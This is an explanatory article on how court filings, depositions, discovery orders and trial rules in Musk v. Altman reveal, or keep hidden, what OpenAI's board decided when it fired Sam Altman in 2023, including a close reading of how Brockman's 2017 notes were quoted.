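# Court records and sworn testimony as evidence of what AI company boards decided

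## The OpenAI board, the lawsuit and the kinds of record

Companies that build advanced AI make many of their most important decisions in closed board meetings. The minutes stay private, and most of what the public learns comes from the company's own announcements. Lawsuits are the main exception, because a US court can order a company to hand over internal documents and its directors to answer questions under oath, and some of that material becomes public. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has gone through this more thoroughly than any other AI company. Its directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within five days. Lawyers later questioned many of the people involved for *Musk v. Altman*, a suit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought over a mostly different grievance.

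### The board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, chiefly Microsoft, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary. The directors therefore had no shareholders to answer to. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches or beats people at most work) benefits humanity. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive without any investor's approval, and Microsoft had no seat on the board.

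Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were the independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. Three more directors had left earlier that year, including Shivon Zilis, who also appears in the lawsuit. A majority required four votes, so the three independent directors needed the vote of at least one employee.

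### Five days

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever joined three other directors in removing Altman, and they told him on a video call. The only reason OpenAI gave in its public statement was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it gave no examples. The directors made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day.

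On Saturday investors and staff pressed for Altman's return. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees in a memo that the board had not fired Altman because of malfeasance or the company's financial or safety practices. He attributed the firing to a breakdown in communication. Lightcap was not a director, so his account was second-hand. Altman came to the San Francisco office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

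On Monday, OpenAI's employees threatened in a letter to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Accounts give the date as either the 21st or the 22nd because it was already Wednesday in New York. D'Angelo was the only director to sit on both the old board and the new one, as Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not, at first, their places on the board.

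### The course of Musk v. Altman

Musk helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He gave it $38 million, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and dropped that case a few months later. On 5 August 2024 his lawyers Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen filed a new 83-page *Complaint* (2024) in federal court, with promissory fraud as its first claim. By November, the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) had added xAI and Zilis as plaintiffs and ran to 107 pages, with at least 26 causes of action.

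Most of Musk's claims were dismissed or dropped before trial. OpenAI (2025) filed its answer and counterclaims against Musk in April 2025. That August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims proceed and permanently dismissed three of Musk's claims, two of them for racketeering, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). Musk dropped the fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before the trial opened, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. His two remaining claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were breach of charitable trust (using money given for a charitable purpose for something else) and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly from doing so). He also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. Among other remedies, he asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according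 to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026).

Altman's firing came up at the trial because Musk's case over his donations depended on jurors believing that Altman had deceived him, and the directors of 2023 had publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour. Neither claim required jurors to decide whether the old board had been right to fire him. The Associated Press described Musk as saying that he was responding to the same deceptive conduct that the board had noticed. Gonzalez Rogers remarked during the trial that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", which Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quoted. Toner and McCauley gave evidence because Altman's honesty with other people was therefore relevant.

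The trial ran in Oakland from 27 April to 18 May 2026, before nine advisory jurors. Judges usually decide claims of this type, but a federal judge may seat a jury to advise her and then rule herself. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had split the case so that the jury would hear the dispute over liability and she alone would decide remedies afterwards, as Fortune (2026) explained beforehand. After deliberating for about two hours, the jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding as the court's own the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, so the remedies phase never took place. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quoted her as "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

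Musk's lawyers immediately announced an appeal. Musk said he would take it to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, 2026). An appeals court would review the judge's own findings, which federal procedure requires her to state, rather than the jury's verdict. The jury was advisory, and the law professor Shari Diamond noted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts have "no standing" with a higher court. Appeals judges overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only for clear error, and Gonzalez Rogers herself hinted that this would make the appeal hard.

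Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, wrote on 26 May that Musk's team was preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case, on antitrust claims that the jury had not heard. It is unconfirmed whether Musk had filed the appeal, or the judge had entered a final judgment, by December 2026. A party can ordinarily appeal only after a judgment that disposes of every claim, so open antitrust claims could delay both the judgment and the appeal. The docket, 4:24-cv-04722 in the Northern District of California, would show whether either had been filed.

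### Why a finding of lateness settles so little

A claim filed after the deadline set by a statute of limitations fails whether or not the accusation is true, so the court need not decide whether it is. Press accounts disagree on the limits in this case. Goldman gave three years, while The Ringer (2026) gave two years for the charitable-trust claim and three for unjust enrichment. Under either account, the dispute was over when the limitation period began. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, Musk testified that he grasped the full change at OpenAI only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion, and OpenAI's lawyers replied that the for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first $1 billion had been public since 2019. They also argued, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years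 before the cut-off.

The verdict did not address the board's firing of Altman in November 2023. The firing took place about three months before Musk's first suit, well within any of those limits, so it cannot have been what he sued over too late. The Decoder reported that the jurors answered only the limitations questions on the verdict form and left the rest blank. The remaining questions concerned charitable trusts and enrichment, and the jury was not asked to decide whether Altman had misled his directors.

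Both sides have described the outcome in ways that could mislead someone who hasn't seen the verdict form. Dechert (2026), the law firm that defended Microsoft, announced in one sentence that the jury had found OpenAI and its founders "not liable" for breach of trust or unjust enrichment and that the claims were out of time. This is legally correct but easy to mistake for an acquittal. Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves, but the court had not decided that. The court neither upheld nor rejected the old board's complaints, and the testimony about them remains in the record for readers to weigh. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged that Altman had "hardly emerged unscathed" from that testimony.

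### The kinds of record

A single case file holds at least seven kinds of record, which differ in who wrote them, whether the writer swore to them, and whether the opposing side had a chance to question the writer. People quote them all as "court documents" without distinguishing between them.

| Record | Oath | Questions from the other side | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleading (complaint, answer or counterclaim) | Usually none | None | That a party made the allegation |
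| Sworn declaration | Yes | None at the time of writing | What the signer is willing to swear to |
| Deposition (sworn questioning before trial) | Yes | Yes | What the witness remembers, or heard from others |
| Contemporaneous document | None | None, though lawyers can question the author | What the author wrote at the time |
| Live testimony | Yes | Yes, in front of judge and jury | What the witness remembers |
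| Judge's order | None | Does not apply | What the court decided, and on what assumptions |
| Verdict | Jurors swear to decide on the evidence | Does not apply | The jurors' answers to the questions on the form |

Musk's amended complaint is labeled "Verified", which means that a plaintiff swore to the facts in it. Federal courts treat a verified complaint as evidence, but only so far as the person who swore to it had personal knowledge. Musk left the board in 2018 and Zilis in early 2023, so neither could have had first-hand knowledge of what the directors said to one another in November 2023. If a defendant's answer admits an allegation, that settles the point between the parties for that case, so OpenAI's answer of April 2025 is worth reading for its admissions as well as its accusations.

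Depositions cover more subjects than trial testimony. Lawyers use them to find out what evidence exists, so they may ask a witness about rumours and other people's conversations, and the transcript will contain answers that no jury would hear. A deposition can also become trial evidence when a witness does not appear in person. According to AI Law Wiki, jurors watched Murati's deposition on video on 6 May.

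Contemporaneous documents (emails, texts, memos, diaries) are not sworn, but historians and judges often trust them more than sworn testimony because the author's memory was fresh and the author was usually not writing for a court. The Next Web called a November 2017 entry in Brockman's personal journal the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. In it he acknowledged that the company could not credibly profess commitment to a nonprofit structure if it meant to become a benefit corporation (a for-profit with a stated public purpose) months later. The entry is very good evidence of what Brockman thought at the time, but much weaker evidence of what anyone else intended. Contemporaneous documents can also be partisan, such as a memo one director writes to persuade the others.

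The exact words of live testimony are hard to get. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California streamed audio of the trial to the public only from 4 May, after Musk had left the stand, and it prohibited recording (*Musk v. Altman trial*, 2026). Press quotations therefore depend on a reporter's notes unless the reporter had the official transcript. Notes can contain errors, and so can summaries. For example, The Next Web put the verdict on a Sunday when it came on a Monday, and AI Law Wiki dates Musk's first suit to 2023 instead of 2024.

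Orders need the most care, because what a judge writes depends on the stage of the case. If a defendant asks for dismissal early in a case, the judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask whether they would amount to a legal claim. If a party asks for judgment without a trial, the judge reads the evidence in the other party's favour and asks whether a reasonable jury could side with it. When Gonzalez Rogers cited Brockman's journal in sending the case to trial in January 2026, she was ruling that jurors should weigh the entry, not that Musk was right about it. Her August 2025 order on OpenAI's counterclaims likewise left open whether Musk had harassed the company. A judge says what she thinks happened only after a trial, and in this case Gonzalez Rogers addressed only the question of timing.

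### What an oath does

Under federal law, a witness under oath commits perjury by wilfully stating, on a material point, something the witness does not believe, and can go to prison for up to five years. A written declaration has the same force if the signer declares at the end, "under penalty of perjury", that the contents are true. Press releases and interviews carry no comparable penalty. Prosecutors seldom bring perjury charges over civil cases, which weakens the deterrent. But the other side's lawyers often have the witness's emails, so a witness who lies risks being exposed in front of the jury.

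Perjury law punishes only statements that the witness knows to be false, so an honest mistake is not perjury, however large. People who testified in spring 2026 were recalling conversations from two and a half years earlier, after extensive press coverage and, for most of them, preparation with lawyers. An evasive answer is not perjury either if it is literally true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a film producer who, when asked if he had ever had a Swiss bank account, replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Court held that the questioning lawyer was responsible for noticing the evasion and pressing for an answer. Anyone who reads a transcript likewise has to check whether each answer addresses the question.

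An oath also does not turn hearsay into first-hand knowledge. The declaration attached to *Plaintiff Elon Musk's Motion for Peremptory Challenge to Judge Ethan P. Schulman* (2024), from the abandoned state case, is an extreme example. Its signer, Iian Jablon, swore under penalty of perjury that the judge was prejudiced against Musk or his lawyers, such that he believed Musk could not get a fair trial. California law lets each side remove one judge by swearing to this formula without giving supporting facts, so the declaration is almost worthless as evidence about the judge. Testimony about a boardroom can have a milder form of the same weakness. If a director swears that an executive told her Altman had lied, her oath covers only what the executive said to her. Evidence that Altman lied would have to come from the executive's own sworn testimony or a document from the time.

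## How board matters enter the court record and what keeps them out

Companies have no general duty to show their board papers to outsiders. Even when a lawsuit forces a company to produce them, much of the material never becomes public.

### Board papers without a lawsuit

The official record of a board meeting is its minutes. US corporate lawyers commonly advise clients to keep them short, recording who attended, what subjects came up and what the directors resolved. Such minutes leave out who argued what, partly because an opponent might quote it in court later. They can show that a vote took place, but rarely why it went the way it did. Directors' emails, texts and private notes usually reveal more about their reasons, but outsiders are much less likely to see them.

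Privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice from a lawyer, keeps more out of the court record. It protects the communication but not the underlying facts, so a director can't refuse to say what Altman told her just because she later repeated it to a lawyer. It also doesn't protect business or public-relations advice from a lawyer. But directors who are thinking of dismissing a chief executive will usually have lawyers in the room, and the company may black out any legal advice recorded in the minutes before handing them over.

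Attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, not to individual directors. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the Supreme Court explained that new managers who take control of a company also take control of its privilege. At OpenAI, the board that took over after November 2023 therefore decides whether to disclose what the company's lawyers told the previous board. Toner and McCauley cannot waive the privilege on their own, even for advice they received themselves.

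OpenAI, like most large US companies, incorporated in Delaware, where section 220 of the corporation law gives shareholders a limited right to inspect a company's books and records. A shareholder must have a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to her interest as a shareholder. Investigating mismanagement counts if she can show a credible basis for suspecting it. If the company refuses, she can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order the inspection. For a long time the statute did not define "books and records", and judges sometimes ordered companies to produce more than formal board papers. In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a shareholder could see emails because Palantir had handled the matter by email instead of through formal documents.

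Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. The law now lists what a shareholder may inspect: the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to directors for their decisions, questionnaires about directors' independence, and a few other formal records. She must describe her purpose and the records she wants with "reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If the company has no minutes, the court may order it to produce their functional equivalent. To get anything further, she must show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the specific records are essential. The company can impose reasonable limits on how she uses the records.

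None of this would have given access to OpenAI's board records in November 2023, because the nonprofit had no shareholders. Since the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI has run its business through a public benefit corporation, whose shareholders have section 220 rights, though only in the narrowed form.

### Requests and disputes over relevance

Discovery covers much more than section 220 does, because a litigant can ask for emails, drafts and private notes as well as formal papers. A board document still has to go through several stages before the public can read it.

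| Stage | Who decides | Test | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The lawyers on each side | Whether the other side has the document or controls it | Whatever nobody asks for or finds |
| Dispute over the request | Usually a magistrate judge | Relevance to a claim or defence, weighed against the burden | Privileged, irrelevant or excessive material |
| Production | The side handing the document over | Whether it qualifies as confidential | Labelled documents, from public view |
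| Use in a motion | The lawyers choose what to file; a judge rules on sealing | "Compelling reasons" or "good cause" for secrecy | Documents nobody files, and sealed passages |
| Trial | The trial judge | The rules of evidence | Inadmissible material, and exhibits nobody uses |

A party begins by sending the other side a written list of the documents it wants, and it subpoenas anyone outside the case, as Sutskever was. Recipients search their own files, so lawyers choose the accounts and search terms before a judge hears about the request.

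Parties to a lawsuit may also disagree about which files a person controls. Musk runs several companies, and a magistrate judge held in July 2025 that he had to produce his business emails from all of them, according to Mealey's *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (2025). X and xAI later argued in a separate Texas lawsuit that Musk's Tesla and SpaceX accounts were outside their control. The judge disagreed, partly because xAI's finance chief had emailed Musk's SpaceX address about xAI business, as 9to5Mac reported.

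Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson handled discovery disputes in *Musk v. Altman*. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that in July 2025 he ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's firing, and agreed with Musk that they were "relevant" to the charitable trust and fraud claims. Relevance is easy to show in discovery, because a document only has to bear on a claim or defence and need not be admissible at trial. Hixson did not have to decide whether the directors had been right about Altman. Musk dropped the fraud claims before trial, but they had already helped justify the order to produce the documents.

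Hixson also granted Musk's request for material on alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman, and told Musk to produce documents supporting the contract he accused OpenAI of violating (MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025)). The following month, a magistrate judge barred OpenAI, for the time being, from further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig's *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (2025)). Gaps like this one in the record result from how a judge schedules a case and are not evidence that a party had something to hide.

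### The fight over the Brockman memo

When Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, he declined to answer questions about his financial stake in OpenAI. The lawyers also learned that the Brockman memo, Sutskever's written criticism of Greg Brockman, still existed. They had not asked for it earlier because everyone thought it was "self-deleting" (Hemmadi, 2025, *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake*).

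On 17 October Hixson ordered Sutskever to produce the memo and to sit for a second deposition. He found that the memo was relevant and that Musk's lawyers "had no basis to know that it was available in discovery" until the first deposition. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) quoted these words but misidentified Brockman, the memo's subject, as its author.

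The second deposition was about Sutskever's possible bias. Musk's lawyers argued that Sutskever stood to lose money if Musk won, so the size of his stake might affect his testimony. Hixson rejected the objection that Sutskever's finances were private.

Sutskever contested the order as "clearly erroneous" and argued that the memo was confidential and outside the agreed scope of his subpoena, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*. He offered to let the lawyers review it under strict confidentiality and to give a narrowly limited video deposition. Musk's side asked Hixson to begin contempt proceedings. Hixson declined because his order had set no firm deadline, and he gave Sutskever until 5 November to comply unless the district judge put the order on hold.

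Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order on 31 October. She agreed with Hixson's analysis and found that he "did not act contrary to law", according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025). A district judge reviewing this kind of ruling asks only whether it was clearly wrong or contrary to law, so her agreement is a weak guide to the memo's value as evidence. She also wrote that the OpenAI board had "reviewed" the memo before firing Altman, but this was a description in a discovery order, not a finding after trial. Showing that a particular director read the memo would still require that director's testimony or a message from the time.

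### Production under a protective order

Handing a document to the other side does not make it public. In large commercial cases the two sides usually agree on a protective order. Many start from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Model Stipulated Protective Order* (2022), though they can change its terms. Under the model, the side producing a document may stamp it "CONFIDENTIAL". The other side may then use it only for that case and show it only to a limited group, including its lawyers, the staff and experts who need it, witnesses at their depositions and the court.

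The model protective order forbids indiscriminate confidentiality labelling, and anyone in the case can challenge a label. If the two sides can't settle the challenge by talking, the side that applied the label must ask the judge to keep it, usually within 21 days of the challenge, or the label is lost. That side must also persuade the judge that the label is justified. But the opposing lawyers can already read the document and use it in the case, so they have little reason to spend money on making it public.

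Within 60 days of the end of the case, including appeals, each side must return or destroy the confidential material it received. Lawyers may keep archive copies of court papers, transcripts and exhibits, but those remain confidential. Under terms like these, a revealing email that no one filed or used at trial would stay private unless the company later agreed to release it or another court ordered its disclosure.

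Litigants sometimes obtain material that was produced in another case. OpenAI produced Brockman's journal to Musk but refused to give it to the newspapers and authors suing it for copyright infringement. Susman Godfrey (2026), a law firm on the copyright side, asked a federal court in January 2026 to order OpenAI to produce the journal, and Magistrate Judge Wang did so in March (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026)). OpenAI also had to hand over deposition transcripts from Musk's case, according to MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions*. These orders let more lawyers read the material but did not make it public.

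### Motions and sealing

A document first has a real chance of becoming public when a lawyer attaches it to a motion, because the default then shifts towards public access. In *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that anyone who wants to seal a court record must usually overcome a "strong presumption in favor of access", a phrase that the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in *Morilha v. Alphabet Inc* (2024). If the record is attached to a motion that could decide the case, the party seeking secrecy must show "compelling reasons" supported by specific facts. If the motion has little connection to the merits, as with most discovery motions, "good cause" is enough.

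Since *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016), the Ninth Circuit has applied the stricter test to any motion "more than tangentially related" to the merits, even one that could not end the case. In a patent suit in the Northern District of California, for example, Judge Lucy Koh applied it to a motion about what the words of a patent meant, because their meaning could decide the suit (*Order re Sealing Motion*, 2017). A judge may therefore seal a board memo when a lawyer attaches it to a discovery letter, then unseal the same memo when someone cites it in asking for judgment.

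Trade secrets are a standard example of a compelling reason for sealing. Embarrassment is not enough, nor is the risk that disclosure will lead to further lawsuits, a rule from *Kamakana* that the court repeated in *Smith v. Diaz*. A "CONFIDENTIAL" stamp is also "not enough to justify sealing", the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) wrote in a patent case against Apple. When one side wants to file a document that the other has stamped, the side that stamped it has seven days to justify keeping it secret, as the court explained in a securities case, also against Apple (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Administrative Motion*). Requests must also be narrow, so judges tend to let a company black out a few lines when it would prefer to seal the whole document.

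A great deal came out this way in *Musk v. Altman*. By 16 January 2026, as the case headed to a jury, the journalist Alex Heath had read thousands of pages of unsealed evidence (*20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). But lawyers had chosen those pages to win motions, and they often file only part of a document. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* posted online, for example, jumps from the cover page to page 128, so someone who reads only the released pages could easily miss an earlier answer that qualifies a later one.

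Gonzalez Rogers allowed little sealing as the trial approached. In footnotes to *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued on 25 March, she denied most requests to seal papers connected with a dispute over Musk's private life and let him redact only one sentence. She allowed Microsoft to seal parts of an expert witness's deposition and postponed deciding whether to seal competitively sensitive information in another.

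### What the jury could hear

*Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) normally allowed the jury to see a numbered exhibit only after the judge had admitted it or both sides had agreed that it was admissible. The lawyers then had to make each admitted exhibit public by 3 pm that day. Admitted exhibits are therefore a better source than the long lists of proposed ones, which include documents that no juror saw.

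Time limits also kept material out, because no side could take jurors through thousands of pages. Musk and the OpenAI defendants had 24 hours each for opening statements, witnesses and closing arguments, and Microsoft had eight.

The rule against hearsay is the exclusion that matters most for board documents. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. A party's own words are not hearsay when its opponent uses them, which is why Musk could put an Altman email before the jury more easily than Altman could. Admissibility also depends on what a document is used to prove. If directors read in a memo that an executive had lied, a lawyer may be able to use the memo to show what they had read before they voted, even if it is inadmissible to prove the lie. Someone who finds that memo among the admitted exhibits should check what the judge admitted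 it for.

*Pretrial Order No. 2* applied the rule to two press articles. On 28 March 2025, The Wall Street Journal published an account of Altman's removal and return, and Musk's lawyers asked McCauley about it in her deposition. Musk did not plan to put the article in evidence, but he wanted to use the testimony that quoted it. Gonzalez Rogers refused because nobody who wrote the article would be testifying, and reading it to a witness could not serve as a "backdoor" for getting it into evidence. She allowed lawyers to ask Toner and McCauley about an article on AI regulation that the two had written for The Economist in May 2024, because they could answer for their own words.

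In ruling on the Journal's article, the judge considered who could be cross-examined, not whether the reporting was accurate. A researcher can still use the article and weigh it by its sources, but should not count a passage as separately confirmed under oath merely because a lawyer read it to McCauley at her deposition.

Gonzalez Rogers also excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts from May 2024 about why he had left. Musk said he was offering them to show that he had had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn sooner, rather than to prove that they were true. The judge pointed out that Musk had already said he reached that conclusion, and hired lawyers to investigate, in 2023. The posts were therefore relevant only as proof of their contents, which made them hearsay.

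Some of the exclusions hurt OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed its restructuring and not objected, and Musk asked the judge to keep this from the jury. She let OpenAI's witnesses mention that the company had negotiated with the two offices, but not give details of the talks or say what the offices decided. She excluded two press releases as hearsay, along with Delaware's letter of non-objection and OpenAI's agreement with California. Nobody from either office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have tested the evidence by cross-examination. She also did not want a "mini-trial" on the negotiations, and she excluded most of the evidence about the WilmerHale review for similar reasons.

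Despite these limits, a lawyer could still ask to use excluded material to impeach a witness (attack their credibility), and could ask the judge to reconsider if the other side raised the subject first. The transcript may therefore contain evidence that the order of 25 March appears to rule out, but its presence does not mean the judge had decided it was reliable.

### Records that never existed or did not survive

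A court order cannot recover a conversation that nobody wrote down or a message that has been deleted from every recipient's phone. Directors settle many matters by phone, and apps such as Signal can erase messages after a set time. Lawyers can still question the participants under oath, but their answers will depend on memory.

Under US law, a person must preserve messages and other evidence once they expect a lawsuit, or should expect one. If they fail to take reasonable steps to preserve messages that are then lost for good, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. The heaviest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the messages were damaging or ending the case, require a finding that the person meant to deprive an opponent of the evidence. A director who used disappearing messages in 2023, before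 anyone expected litigation, would have broken no rule of discovery, but those messages would still be missing from the historical record.

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of destroying evidence systematically and on purpose. The accusation came in the Texas lawsuit in which X and xAI are suing Apple and OpenAI over the integration of ChatGPT into Apple's devices. OpenAI relied on a sworn declaration from a former xAI finance chief, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said disappearing messages were the default way to communicate at xAI. He also said that he discussed business with Musk only over Signal and XChat, X's messaging service, and that Musk set the messages to delete within a week. He did not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents for Musk's existing lawsuit against OpenAI.

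His account of his own messages with Musk is first-hand, and he gave it under penalty of perjury. But his statement that Musk chose these settings "to ensure that communications were not preserved" is an inference about Musk's motives. He also now works for OpenAI, which gives him a reason to favour its side.

OpenAI's motion also describes xAI's answers, which xAI had marked as confidential. When OpenAI asked xAI to admit that executives had used disappearing-message apps for messages relevant to the case, xAI first objected that the question was irrelevant. On 31 December 2025 it amended its answer, denying the request on the basis that it was not currently aware of any such communications. OpenAI called this a "non-denial denial", because deleted messages leave nothing to be aware of. If OpenAI described the answer fairly, the criticism is sound, since the answer does not address whether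 executives used the apps. However, the answer is not an admission that they did, and it is unconfirmed whether the court has ruled on the accusation.

Getting Musk's messages produced has been a problem in *Musk v. Altman* as well. OpenAI's motion quoted a September 2025 order from that case, in which the court wrote that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with the production of text messages from Musk. MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Texas court on 29 May 2026 that X and xAI had produced only ten emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and none of his Signal or XChat messages.

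## Checking quotations in filings against the full documents

Most people first see a court exhibit as a few words quoted in one side's argument. The 2017 dispute over who would control OpenAI is a useful test case because Musk's lawyers, OpenAI and the judge all quoted the same private notes in different ways.

That year the four founders, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, came to doubt that a nonprofit could raise enough money and discussed creating a for-profit company. They disagreed over how much of it Musk would control. Throughout, Brockman kept electronic notes that combined private reflection with a record of calls and meetings. Musk's lawyers obtained the notes in discovery and call them a diary. Passages from the notes, and from Brockman's deposition about them, appeared in public filings in mid-January 2026 (Swift, 2026, *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming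 US trial against Musk*).

OpenAI complained that Musk had "cherry-picked" the notes. Its *The truth Elon left out* (16 January 2026) sets extracts from his court filing beside longer passages from the originals. Three of the quoted fragments show that context can affect quotations in different ways.

### "Essentially philanthropic"

Musk's lawyers wrote that he insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". The words come from notes of a September 2017 call, in which Musk tells the others they have to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor". He adds that the new entity would be a B-corp (a benefit corporation) or a C-corp (an ordinary company).

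The lawyers supplied the word "remain". Musk was proposing the change, although without the context he seems to be resisting it. But the context doesn't show that he wanted an ordinary business, because he also said that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form" and that they must not lose the "moral high ground".

OpenAI's commentary overstates the evidence in the other direction. The company claimed that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", but in the published notes the founders do not settle who would own or control the new entity. OpenAI also credited Sutskever, not Musk, with the idea of tying the for-profit to the mission, but Musk had raised its philanthropic character before Sutskever said anything about structure.

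### "It was a lie"

This fragment comes from Brockman's notes for 6 November 2017. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a time and promising not to poach staff. Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as Brockman worrying about how to conceal his plans.

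In the next lines, Brockman wrote that they should instead tell Musk they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape". He was deciding against a promise he might break. In context, the fragment shows that Brockman knew a commitment would be dishonest if they soon converted, but it is not an admission that he had already lied.

Another line in the same notes is harder to explain away. Brockman predicted a "very nasty fight" over a conversion and wrote that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit, "just without him". OpenAI's longer passage doesn't soften this. As OpenAI reproduced the filing, Musk's lawyers left out the last three words. The omission matters because Musk had himself been negotiating over a for-profit, so Brockman expected him to complain about a continuing wish for one that excluded him. OpenAI replied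 that the preference for a B-corp "was not a secret" and that Musk and his staff knew of it, but it quoted no document from the time showing this.

### "Morally bankrupt"

Later in the same notes, after a meeting with Musk, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it to a B-corp without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers quoted him fairly, because the longer passage doesn't change the meaning. But Brockman was judging something he had not done. Whether the sentence counts against him depends on whether he had in mind what OpenAI did in 2019, when it created a for-profit after Musk had left and Altman had sent him the proposed terms.

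The lawyers put this sentence, the "lie" passage and the prediction about Musk's story into a single paragraph. In the notes, Brockman seems to have written the "lie" passage before the meeting, while deciding what to say, and the "morally bankrupt" passage afterwards. A reader of the filing would take them for one train of thought.

The wording also varies between sources. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026) has "By the way" where the notes have "btw", probably because the blog took the sentence from a deposition transcript, in which the court reporter writes down what a lawyer reads aloud. A news report of the trial, *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*, put "and turn it into a B-Corp" in quotation marks, although Brockman never wrote that phrase. It preserves his meaning, but a search for it in the exhibit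 would find nothing.

### Gaps in OpenAI's version

OpenAI's extracts are longer than Musk's, but OpenAI chose them. It added red emphasis to lines that favored it. It also cut an unknown amount of text, marked "[...]", directly after "just without him", the most damaging line in the passage.

The judge's ruling may contain part of the missing text. She quoted a sentence from the same exhibit in which Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever had told Musk they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit" and would raise money there. OpenAI's extract doesn't include this sentence, which would fit naturally in the gap. The sentence helps OpenAI because it contains no promise to stay a nonprofit, but Musk can point out that it doesn't mention the for-profit Brockman and Sutskever still wanted.

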